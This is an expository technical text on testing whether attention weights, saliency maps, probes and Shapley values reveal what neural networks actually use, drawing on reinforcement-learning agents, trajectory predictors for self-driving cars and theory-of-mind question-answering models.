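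Researchers who explained agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network, seldom made such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them used these maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of the nine that relied on attention did.

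Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a form that an experiment can refute, by specifying which object is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. For ToMMY, the claim would be that the past pick-up has a high weight because the network has learned that the ball's colour reveals a preference, and that changing the ball's colour therefore changes the predicted colour.

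To test claims of this kind, they used versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can change the game's state directly. The game draws the new picture itself, so the picture is one the game could have produced. Many saliency methods blur or mask pixels instead, which doesn't guarantee this. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things. An example would be swapping in another actor's whole episode to test the effect of colour.

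Atrey and colleagues first tested agents playing *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often knock a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other, so the map depended on location as well as on the tunnel. The researchers did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so this result weakens the map as evidence of aiming but does not show that the agent wasn't aiming.

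Atrey and colleagues also measured behaviour in their test on *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed almost the same pattern over time in each case. The agent's behaviour depended on the score, but the saliency map gave almost no indication of how.

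The maps also seemed to highlight enemies when they came close. But over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship with its saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference. Measuring a supposed pattern over many frames can therefore refute it before anyone designs an intervention. Atrey and colleagues tested gradient, perturbation and object maps on two games but did not test attention weights, so their results do not show how often claims based on attention fail. They also expect repeated interventions to work poorly on recurrent agents, which can retain traces of earlier changes. An analyst with a recorded episode can avoid this problem by re-encoding the episode from the first step for each intervention.

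### Switching off attention heads

In a transformer, the analyst can also intervene on a whole attention head. *Head ablation* multiplies the output of head $h$ by a switch $\xi_h$ before the layer adds up its heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_h \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(x)$$

Changing $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0 removes the head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it.

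The other 88 heads still mattered as a group. When Michel and colleagues removed heads together, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's without a noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Removing the heads that read the source sentence during translation did the most damage. Keeping only one of these heads in the last layer lowered the translation quality score by at least 13.5 points, from 36 for the intact model. An observer that uses queries from the current episode to read past ones does something similar, so its heads may be harder to replace than heads that attend within a single sequence.

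Removing a head can also have little effect because other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer was removed from a language model, a later attention layer contributed more. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70 per cent for this compensation. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 units to the score for red would lower the score by only 0.6.

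One explanation is that backup heads become active when others fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent backups were already active and opposing the removed part. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to those for the opposite verdict and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these units were counterweights, which opposed the main neurons less as the signal weakened. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend in the line. The researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ in other parts of a network.

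Head ablation shows whether the network needs a head, but not which past event the head transmits information about. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* adds that one head can serve several functions, and removing it would disrupt them all. A more specific test measures how much turning the red ball blue changes the prediction, first with the head in place and then without it. If the effect is equally large without the head, the network does not need that head to transmit the colour.

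### Information that is present but unused

Even without labels, networks learn information that a probe can read but the prediction may not use. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to continue recordings of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The recordings had no subgoal labels, yet linear probes could predict the actors' subgoals from the transformer's deeper layers. This shows that those layers contained information about the subgoals, but a further test would be needed to show whether the model used it to predict the next action.

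Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a test of this kind. They train a linear probe to predict a property, then remove from every state the directions that the probe relied on. If $W$ is the probe's matrix and $h$ a state, they project $h$ with a matrix $P$ chosen so that

$$W P h = 0$$

They repeat this with new probes until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they check whether the network still performs its original task. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

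A probe on BERT was 85 per cent accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, while always guessing the most common answer would have been 59 per cent accurate. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing information about detailed parts of speech reduced it from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent, while removing random directions left it at 56.5 per cent. The final layer therefore seemed to use parts of speech but not phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property affected word prediction.

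*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) scores a probe by dividing its improvement over always giving the most common answer by the largest possible improvement. By this measure, probes of BERT score 0.63 for phrase beginnings and 0.53 for labels marking names of people and places. The name labels were harder to read, yet removing that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 10.9 percentage points.

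These results also depend on the task and the method. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than the random control did. For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7 per cent, but random removal also reduced it to 12 per cent, so most of the drop came from the amount removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two methods that remove a property more precisely. It also describes adding the property back, which should restore performance if the removal took out nothing else important.

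Removing the information tests whether the network needs it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), patching the part of a state that a probe has identified tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour. For an observer, this means replacing only the colour component of its states with the colour component from the blue run. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares such edits with equally large edits in a random direction.

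Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, a small probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes that received only the picture of the board did much worse, so the agent had worked out much of the answer. Bush and colleagues then edited these internal plans, which led the agent to form and carry out different ones.

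### An observer designed for intervention

Doering and colleagues' model, Structured Machine Theory of Mind, reduces everything it uses from a pedestrian's past to two lists of 24 numbers, each with one number per place the pedestrian might visit. The first list estimates how much the pedestrian likes each place, and the second estimates whether the pedestrian believes each place is open. Because the first list represents preferences, there is no need to search for the states that do.

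One transformer infers the preferences from ten past walks. Another reads five recent walks, and the model combines the outputs of both to infer the beliefs. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often but has stopped, for example, the pedestrian may believe that it has closed. A third transformer summarises the current walk as a vector $z_\tau$. The prediction depends only on the two lists and this vector:

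$$\text{goal scores} = \text{MLP}([\hat\pi,\ \hat b,\ z_\tau])$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the list of preferences and $\hat b$ is the list of beliefs. The simulator supplies the true values of both during training. An analyst can change either list and leave everything else as it was. Changing $\hat\pi$ shows whether the prediction depends on the estimated preferences, but not which past walk produced the estimate. To find that out, the analyst would still have to edit a past walk and re-encode it.

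Doering and colleagues replaced the preferences with those for another type of activity when the pedestrian was halfway to the goal. One replacement spread all the preference evenly over the four places for that activity, and raised their total predicted probability by an average of 0.344. The other, more realistic replacement used the average estimate for pedestrians who had set out to do that activity, and had an effect of about 0.15. Both effects were in the expected direction for nearly all pairs of activities.

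The effects of beliefs were less clear. Doering and colleagues marked the pedestrian's real destination as closed and the alternatives of the same type as open. In the simulator, pedestrians never set out for a place they believe to be closed, so an ideal observer would reduce the destination's probability to zero. The model reduced it by an average of only 0.015 for pedestrians it had trained on and 0.024 for new ones. The alternatives gained about 0.006 in total. Each group had only 15 pedestrians, with many walks each. When the walks were averaged for each pedestrian, the reduction was still clear for the new pedestrians (p = 0.0006) but borderline for those the model had trained on (p = 0.052).

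Learning about beliefs could do little to improve the model's predictions, because pedestrians wrongly believed at most five of the 24 places to be closed. A version without the belief list predicted destinations about as well as the full model. When Doering and colleagues trained the model on pedestrians with more false beliefs, it identified those beliefs better and its predictions depended on them more.

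A stricter test compared the edited model with a simulated pedestrian whose preferences or beliefs had changed in the same way. The model's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five predictions included that destination in 33 to 47 per cent, which was more often than chance. When the data contained few false beliefs, marking the original destination as closed raised its predicted probability by 0.001 to 0.002. The earlier test had included only destinations among the pedestrian's three favourites, which may partly explain the difference.

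## Road and pedestrian prediction: which other agents the models use

Self-driving cars have to predict where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will go. Researchers have tested what information these prediction models use more directly than they have for any other kind of observer. The actor is the person or vehicle whose path the model predicts, and the input is usually a few seconds of everyone's movement. Most of the studies score each surrounding agent rather than each moment, so they can show that a prediction depends on a cyclist but not whether it depends on what the cyclist did at a particular step. The same methods can be used to study events in a memory, because a network can weight them and an experimenter can remove them, just as with neighbours in a scene. The numerical results are less applicable, since a few seconds of walking rarely include an action that reveals a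 goal as clearly as picking up a red ball.

Papers on road and pedestrian prediction also use attention plots as evidence. In an example from *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024), a car waits for pedestrians to cross, and the slower one gets the highest attention score. The paper takes this as a sign that the prediction accounts for that pedestrian. *AgentFormer* (2021) reports that its model attends more to the actor's own path, to recent time steps and to nearby agents.

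### Recent steps and older ones

One study did score individual moments. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to predict 4.8 seconds of walking from the previous 3.2 seconds, then used gradients to measure how much each past movement influenced the prediction. The latest movement had 68.2 per cent of the influence in a feed-forward network and 80.3 per cent in a recurrent one. The movement before it had about 8 per cent in both.

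Retraining the networks on the latest movement alone did not raise the average error, which went from 0.42 to 0.41 metres in the first network and from 0.41 to 0.40 in the second. This shows that the older steps were unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the original networks ignored them, because the gradients attributed between a fifth and a third of the influence to those steps.

Later results are more mixed. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (2023) found the lowest errors when models used all eight observed steps, but the longer history reduced one model's error by only 0.4 centimetres. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested four vehicle predictors with either 1.5 or 4.5 seconds of history. At four observations a second, the longer history reduced one model's error from 0.824 to 0.730 but raised another's from 1.484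 to 2.318.

An observer may still need past episodes, which may contain a preference that the last few steps do not show. However, the pattern in *AgentFormer* is weak evidence of reasoning about intentions, because a rule that extends the last movement in a straight line also relies on the most recent steps.

### Attention compared with removal

In *Importance is in your attention*, Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022) compared each agent's attention score with how far the self-driving car's predicted path moved when they removed that agent. They scored agents by the length of the vector each added to the attention output, which is close to norm-weighted attention, and removed them one at a time from 2,000 driving scenes.

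The correlation between the score and the movement was 0.477 for the highest-scoring agent in each scene, 0.341 for the second-highest and 0.211 for the third. The score's correlation with the change in the prediction's error was lower, at 0.228 for the highest-scoring agent. Even with a correlation of 0.477, a linear fit leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the score is informative on average but a poor guide to any single prediction.

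Hazard and colleagues take the decline from first to third as a sign that the network gives the most attention to the most important agents. But a correlation measures how closely scores and effects vary together, not how large the effects are. The average movement at each rank would have been a better test.

### Shapley values

Removing one agent at a time can miss the influence of agents whose effects overlap. If two pedestrians block the road, the car stops because of them, but removing either one changes nothing because the other is still in the way. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, account for this by averaging an agent's contribution over every combination of the other agents.

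| Agents the model receives | Prediction error (metres) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.10 |
| Cyclist only | 0.90 |
| Parked car only | 1.20 |
| Both | 1.05 |

Adding the cyclist first changes the error by −0.20, and adding it after the parked car changes it by −0.15, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.175. Adding the parked car changes the error by +0.10 if it comes first and +0.15 if it comes second, so its value is +0.125. The two values sum to −0.05, the change in error from including both agents instead of neither. The total can therefore be small even when one agent reduces the error a lot, because another increases it by almost as much.

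For a set $N$ of $n$ agents, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the error when the model receives only the agents in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose the error is 2.0 without the two pedestrians and 1.0 with either or both. Each pedestrian then has a value of −0.5, although removing only one has no effect. Two red pick-ups in an observer's memory would share the credit in the same way. Calculating the values exactly takes $2^n$ runs of the model for $n$ agents, or more than a million for 20, so researchers usually sample random orders instead.

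Because $v$ is an error, these values measure how much each agent improves the prediction's accuracy. An agent can change the prediction a great deal without changing its accuracy. To measure how much the prediction depends on each agent, an analyst can let $v$ be the log-probability of the goal that the observer originally predicted.

### Real neighbours and random ones

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied Shapley values to several path predictors in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021). They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the actor, and removed the actor's own past by replacing it with a record of standing still. They took the score of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged these scores over all scenes. As a control, they added a random agent from another time or place, which should contribute nothing.

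They used three common datasets: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset (campus traffic) and nuScenes (city driving). On all three, the actor's own past contributed most and the best neighbour contributed almost nothing. The random agent scored about the same as the real neighbours, even though the comparison favoured them by setting the best of several against a single random agent. Removing all the neighbours raised the error of Trajectron++, one of the predictors, from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH-UCY and left it at 0.49 on nuScenes.

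The result was different on SportVU, which tracks players and the ball in professional basketball games. Removing the neighbours raised the error of Trajectron++ from 4.86 to 6.62, and real neighbours scored well above random ones. The design could evidently learn to use other agents when they mattered enough. Makansi and colleagues caution that a score near zero does not prove that a neighbour had no influence on the actor, since the model may have failed to learn that influence. Because they kept only the most helpful neighbour, their score cannot reveal neighbours that make the prediction worse.

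The random agent would be a useful control for an observer with a memory. An analyst could add an episode from an unrelated actor, label it as the observed actor's, and compare its effect with that of a genuine episode. If the effects are equally large and in the same direction whatever the unrelated actor preferred, the observer is not extracting the observed actor's preference.

### Removing the agents that people consider irrelevant

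In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label which agents a good predictor should use. Five labellers viewed each 20-second scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording car's place. An agent counted as relevant if at least one labeller marked it, and on average only 13 per cent of agents met this standard. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the other agents, which should not affect the car's path, and ran three types of predictor.

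Each predictor outputs six possible paths, and the error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of the six. Averaged over all scenes, the error hardly changed. For a model called MultiPath++, it rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the error fell in 43 per cent of scenes, so the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. When Roelofs and colleagues averaged the size of each change regardless of direction, the result was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model. An analyst who edits an observer's memory should likewise report the average size of the effects, because a signed average can be near zero even when the observer depends strongly on what was edited.

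Deleting the relevant agents changed MultiPath++'s error by 41 per cent, barely more than the 37 per cent for the irrelevant ones, but there were far more irrelevant agents to delete. When the researchers deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones, the change was 16 per cent. They suggest that the models had seldom seen such empty scenes in training and may use parked cars to work out where the road is. After the deletion, the models predicted paths that broke traffic rules in some scenes.

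In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), Rahimi, Luan and colleagues criticise both the labels and the deletions. The labellers did not have to trace indirect influence, so they could leave out the first car in a queue even though its braking would eventually slow the actor. Agents that make no difference individually may also matter together. When the researchers reran simulated crowds without chosen pedestrians, the actor often changed its path if more than two neighbours that had each seemed irrelevant were missing. The true path after a mass deletion may therefore differ from the recorded one, and some of the models' apparent fragility may be a correct response. A list of revealing moments has a similar weakness if it leaves out many steps that each carry a little evidence.

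### Agents that help and agents that do harm

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, calculated a Shapley value for every surrounding agent, partly because Jain and Wallace had found that attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance. They measured error with the negative log-likelihood, which is large when a model gives the true path a low probability. They call agents that reduce this error "Super Agents" and those that increase it "Confounding Agents".

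The *insertion test* starts with no surrounding agents and adds them in order, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error, measured as the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted one, first falls and then rises. The table gives this error at three points in the test. Errors on the two datasets are not comparable.

| Model and dataset | No surrounding agents | Only the helpful ones | All of them |
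|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop, Waymo (two actors together) | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

In QEANet, the helpful agents reduce the error by 0.155, and adding the other agents cancels about 60 per cent of that gain. In MTR, adding the others raises the error by only 0.005. The harm therefore varies widely between models, at least in the Waymo scenes with at most 24 agents to which Jost and colleagues limited this analysis.

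QEANet also could not reach 0.961 in practice, because identifying the helpful agents requires knowing the true path. Selecting agents with hindsight would lower the error somewhat even if their effects were random. Still, the harmful agents hurt predictions much less on QEANet's training scenes than on new ones, which suggests that the network had learned coincidences from its training data.

Jost and colleagues then compared MTR's Shapley values with the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Relevant agents were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the prediction, and the others matched the random baseline. The researchers conclude that the model does not prioritise the relevant agents, but their removal test suggests that it does. Deleting the relevant agents changed MTR's error by 61.7 per cent, while deleting all the others changed it by 12.7 per cent.

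These results are compatible because the comparison with the labels measures how often an agent helps, not how much. A few relevant agents with very large effects could account for the 61.7 per cent, even if most relevant agents had small effects in either direction. Some of the change may also be appropriate, since the car might have taken another path without those agents. MTR therefore depends much more on the agents that people consider relevant, but this does not reliably improve its predictions.

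### Limiting what the model can use

To filter out unhelpful agents, Jost and colleagues added a *conditional information bottleneck*, a module that compresses what the network knows about the neighbours before it combines this with the actor's own history. Let $X$ be the information about the neighbours, $T$ its compressed version, $H$ the actor's history and $Y$ the actor's future path. Training minimises

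$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T \mid H) + \beta\, I(X;T \mid H)$$

Here $I(Y;T \mid H)$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing $T$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when $H$ is already known. The first term rewards information that helps to predict the path, and the second penalizes all the information the module keeps. The number $\beta$ sets how strong this penalty is, and is not a temperature here.

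The bottleneck reduced QEANet's error from 1.053 to 1.042 and slightly reduced MTR's and EDA's, but it increased LAformer's and BeTop's. MTR became a little less sensitive to losing irrelevant agents, with the change falling from 12.7 to 11.6 per cent, but also less sensitive to losing relevant ones, with the change falling from 61.7 to 58.1 per cent. The relevant agents that had consistently helped MTR now helped it more, but their number did not rise. The bottleneck seems to have made the models generally steadier without making them better at distinguishing relevant agents from irrelevant ones.

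Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, try to make attention itself follow relevance. Their model, CRiTIC, contains a separate network that gives each pair of agents a gate between 0 and 1, which estimates whether one influences the other. If $\Phi$ is the matrix of ordinary attention weights, $A$ the matrix of gates and $V$ the normalised values, the gated read is

$$(\Phi \odot A)\,V + \alpha\,\big(\Phi \odot (1-A)\big)\,\varepsilon$$

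The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the noise's strength. An agent with an attention weight of 0.5 and a gate of 0.1 contributes its value with a weight of 0.05, and during training the other 0.45 multiplies noise. A further penalty keeps most gates nearly closed, so the few open gates have to go to agents that improve the prediction. After training, $\alpha$ is zero and a threshold makes each gate fully open or fully closed.

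With about 4 per cent of the gates open, deleting the irrelevant agents changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for MTR, the model it builds on. But CRiTIC's ordinary error was higher, at 0.389 against MTR's 0.339. With 20 per cent of the gates open, deleting the irrelevant agents changed CRiTIC's error by 16.0 per cent, and its ordinary error was 0.362. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model ignoring every neighbour would be perfectly robust in this test, so robustness alone is not evidence of good selection.

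The gates agreed only modestly with the human labels. The area under their precision-recall curve was 0.373, while a random ranking would score about 0.13 if 13 per cent of agents were relevant.

A plot of CRiTIC's gated weights is better evidence of which agents the model uses than a plot of ordinary attention, because an agent with a closed gate adds nothing to the attention output. That agent could still affect the prediction indirectly, since the network that sets the gates takes in information about every agent. An analyst who built such gates into an observer's memory would therefore still have to edit past events and re-encode them to test whether they affect the prediction.

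### Agreement between training runs

Jost and colleagues also checked whether the same agents helped each time. When they ran one trained QEANet five times with different random seeds for its predictions, most agents either helped in nearly every run or did harm in nearly every run. But across five QEANets trained with different seeds, which agents helped varied almost as much as it would by chance. Agreement between training runs of MTR also remained low with the bottleneck.

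This result is important because an analyst who repeatedly tested a single trained QEANet would find a stable pattern and might attribute it to the design, even though much of it came from that one training run.

However, the comparison uses only the sign of each agent's effect. Agents with tiny effects could help one network and harm another even if all five networks agreed on the few agents that mattered most. Two networks could also depend equally on the same cyclist, with only one predicting correctly. The result is therefore strong evidence that the networks differ in which agents help them, but weaker evidence that they use different agents.

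Accuracy also varies between runs. Schumann and colleagues trained each of their four predictors nine times, changing the random seed and the data split. Over the nine runs, the predictor FJMP was sometimes better and sometimes worse than another, Wayformer, at predicting several agents together, although it had seemed the best in a single run. Wayformer's results varied little, so the instability depends partly on the predictor's design.

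Observers in ToMMY's preference task may agree with each other more than these predictors do. The surrounding agents reduced QEANet's error by only 0.063 in total, so training runs could differ in how they used those agents with little effect on the error. A past pick-up, however, can reveal the whole preference. An analyst would have to train several observers to test whether they agree more.

With five observer networks, the analyst should report the weight mass and the effect of changing the ball's colour separately for each. Three networks might depend on the pick-up while the other two do not, and an average would not show that difference.

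## Models that read stories about people

An agent's past can also be presented as a short story, which a network reads before answering a question about what a character believes, wants or will do next. The network is the observer, the character is the actor, and the memory slots hold sentences or words. Stories suit this check because the revealing moment is usually a sentence that a reader can identify and an experimenter can alter by changing one word. But test stories often come from a few templates, so a network can attend to the right sentence and answer correctly by following a rule that doesn't involve beliefs.

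### A separate memory for each character

*How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) tested a memory network on stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test. In a false-belief story, Sally puts the milk in the pantry and Anne moves it to the fridge while Sally is away. The correct answer to "Where did Sally search for the milk?" is then the pantry. In a true-belief story, Sally never leaves, so the correct answer is the fridge.

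The network stores each sentence as a key and a value, and the question supplies the query. Some versions read from this memory several times. Unlike ToMMY, this network gets all its information about the story through these reads.

It still performed poorly. Even when the training stories were split evenly between the true-belief and false-belief forms, the median accuracy on both tests was about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two places in the story.

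Another of their training conditions shows how a plot of the weights could mislead. Grant and colleagues trained the network on stories that state the belief outright, such as "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry". It then passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief test. They infer that it had learned to pick out the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In the false-belief story, that is the sentence in which Sally puts the milk in the pantry, and an ideal observer would use it too. The attention weights of a network following this rule would therefore peak in the right place. The true-belief story contains the same sentence, but Sally has since seen the milk move, so the rule gives the wrong answer. A good set of test stories needs pairs in which the same sentence gives the answer in one story but not in the other.

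Grant and colleagues then gave each character a separate memory and added one for an "oracle" that sees everything. They specified which sentences each character had observed, so Sally's memory in a false-belief story lacks the sentence about the fridge. The network reads each memory separately, and another softmax weights the memories by how well what it read from each one matches the question.

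When the training stories covered all the templates, this version was nearly perfect on both tests. Grant and colleagues plotted the weights on the three memories. The network put the most weight on Sally's memory in false-belief stories and weighted the three evenly in true-belief stories. In a true-belief story the three memories hold the same sentences, so any weights would return the same result, and even weights don't indicate a failure.

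The false-belief plot is stronger evidence than most attention plots because the memories support different answers and the network can combine them only through these weights. However, the annotations already specified what Sally saw, which was the hard part to work out. The questions are also always about Sally, the character who may have missed the move, so a network that favoured whichever memory lacked the move would produce the same plot. Asking where Anne would search in the same stories would show whether the network does this or selects the memory of the character in the question.

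Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, later put several stories into the memory at once and asked about more kinds of belief. The best network with separate memories answered 91.1 per cent of all questions correctly, and the best one with a single memory answered 82.4 per cent. But on the classic question of where Sally will look in a false-belief story, they scored 56.4 and 17.3 per cent. Much of the difficulty came from the other stories. When Nematzadeh and colleagues cut the memory from 50 sentences to 10, enough for at most two stories, the single-memory network reached 97.5 per cent on this question.

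### Using attention to diagnose a failure

In *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) used attention weights to investigate why a memory network failed on questions about what Sally believes (first-order questions) but succeeded on questions about what Anne thinks Sally believes (second-order questions). People find second-order questions harder. The data contained three types of story.

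| Story | Who leaves | Where will Sally look? | Where does Anne think Sally will look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Nobody | New place | New place |
| False belief | Sally, before the move | Old place | Old place |
| Second-order false belief | Sally, before the move; Anne, after it; then Sally returns and sees the milk | New place | Old place |

Burns and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all the stories of each type. The averages differed between types for second-order questions, where the weights fell on sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen", but hardly differed for first-order questions. Judging by the table, this may be because the network only has to detect whether anybody "exited" to answer the second-order question, while the first-order question requires it to distinguish two types of story that both contain this word and share most of their sentences.

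To test this explanation, they changed the training data so that the first-order answer in false-belief stories was, wrongly, the new place. The networks then answered every first-order question in line with the altered data. This is a weak test because the first-order answer is now the new place in all three types, so a network can answer correctly without using information about who left. Nematzadeh and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the first-order answers match the second-order ones. The answer then still depends on whether somebody left, and median accuracy was again close to 100 per cent.

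The attention weights suggested an explanation, and retraining the network on altered answers tested it. That experiment could have shown that the attention maps were misleading. The same maps don't prove that the network was reasoning. On second-order questions, it answered correctly and gave weight to Sally's departure, where a person would also look, but a rule about one word could produce both results.

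### Shortcuts in the datasets

Rules of this kind work on many newer datasets. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues audited eight datasets for testing theory of mind in language models. They gave a language model sample questions with their answers and asked it to propose simple rules, then turned each rule into code and ran it on other questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the correct answer.

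Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. Hi-ToM's questions are about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks. Answering with the place where the object was when the outermost character left was right 95 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent on the most deeply nested questions. In ExploreToM, two rules gave 87 per cent accuracy. One was to answer with the only room in the story, and the other was to answer with the last container mentioned.

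Training a model on one set of stories can make it worse on another. Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM. Its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62.0 to 94.3 per cent, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6 to 35.3 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts in the other four datasets, which include OpenToM and ToMATO, but they acknowledge that undiscovered ones may remain. *ToMATO* (2025) had already reported fewer misleading links between single words and correct answers in its own dataset than in the three others it examined. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) raises the broader doubt that a test may measure reading and keeping track of events more than reasoning about beliefs, if checking the tracked events is enough to solve it. By early 2026, the leading language models often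 passed short Sally-Anne tests but trailed people on harder ones, and errors on a harder test may come from losing track of events in a long story.

An attention check has the same problems. The Hi-ToM rule uses the sentence in which a character leaves and the sentence that places the object, and an annotator would probably mark both as revealing. High attention weight on them would therefore be equally consistent with applying the rule and with reasoning about beliefs.

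### Attention maps as evidence of what training taught

Zhong and colleagues also trained models on the datasets without shortcuts. In their preferred method, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for using the required format and giving the correct answer. The reward does not depend on attention. This model scored 89.1 per cent on OpenToM, compared with 83.1 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers (supervised fine-tuning).

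To explain the improvement, they plotted the last layer's attention, averaged over its heads, with the words the model wrote on one axis and the sentences of the story on the other. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, then Grant moves a banana away, and the model must answer how Matthew feels about this. The trained model's attention weights formed bands over the two sentences that decide the answer. The original model also wrote out its reasoning, but its attention was more spread out. The model with supervised fine-tuning attended mostly to later, irrelevant sentences.

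Zhong and colleagues went further than most researchers who publish such plots by scoring 100 stories, half from OpenToM and half from ToMATO. For each story, three PhD students independently marked the smallest set of sentences sufficient to determine the answer. Sentences marked by at least two of them counted as *anchors*. The researchers then ranked each story's sentences by the average attention they received while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. The model passed a story if all the anchors were among the top three sentences or, when there were more than three anchors, if the top three sentences were all anchors. It passed on 89 per cent of stories.

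The chance level depends on the number of anchors $k$ and the number of sentences $n$. If the ranking were random, the probability that all the anchors would be in the top three is

$$P = \binom{n-k}{3-k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{3}, \qquad k \le 3$$

For a ten-sentence story, this probability is 30 per cent with one anchor, 6.7 per cent with two, and 0.8 per cent with three. A random ranking therefore cannot explain the 89 per cent, even if every story had only one anchor.

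A model with a fixed preference for late sentences would also score well if the anchors tend to come late in the story. More importantly, Zhong and colleagues report coverage only for the model trained by reinforcement learning. If the original model had also passed for 85 per cent of the stories, the training would explain little of the result.

The written reasoning could also cause high coverage. A model that writes "Grant moved the banana" will probably attend to the sentence it is paraphrasing, so high coverage may show only that the model mentions the important events. Coverage would be the same whether or not the answer followed from the reasoning. The model with supervised fine-tuning writes only an answer, so its attention map has no reasoning to compare.

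Their test with rewritten stories is better evidence. They used GPT-5 to change the few words that decide the answer, for example from "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer changed but the story still made sense. This is equivalent to editing a past event and re-encoding the episode.

| Model | OpenToM, original | OpenToM, rewritten | Right both times, at least | ToMATO, original | ToMATO, rewritten | Right both times, at least |
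|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 70.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 83.7% |

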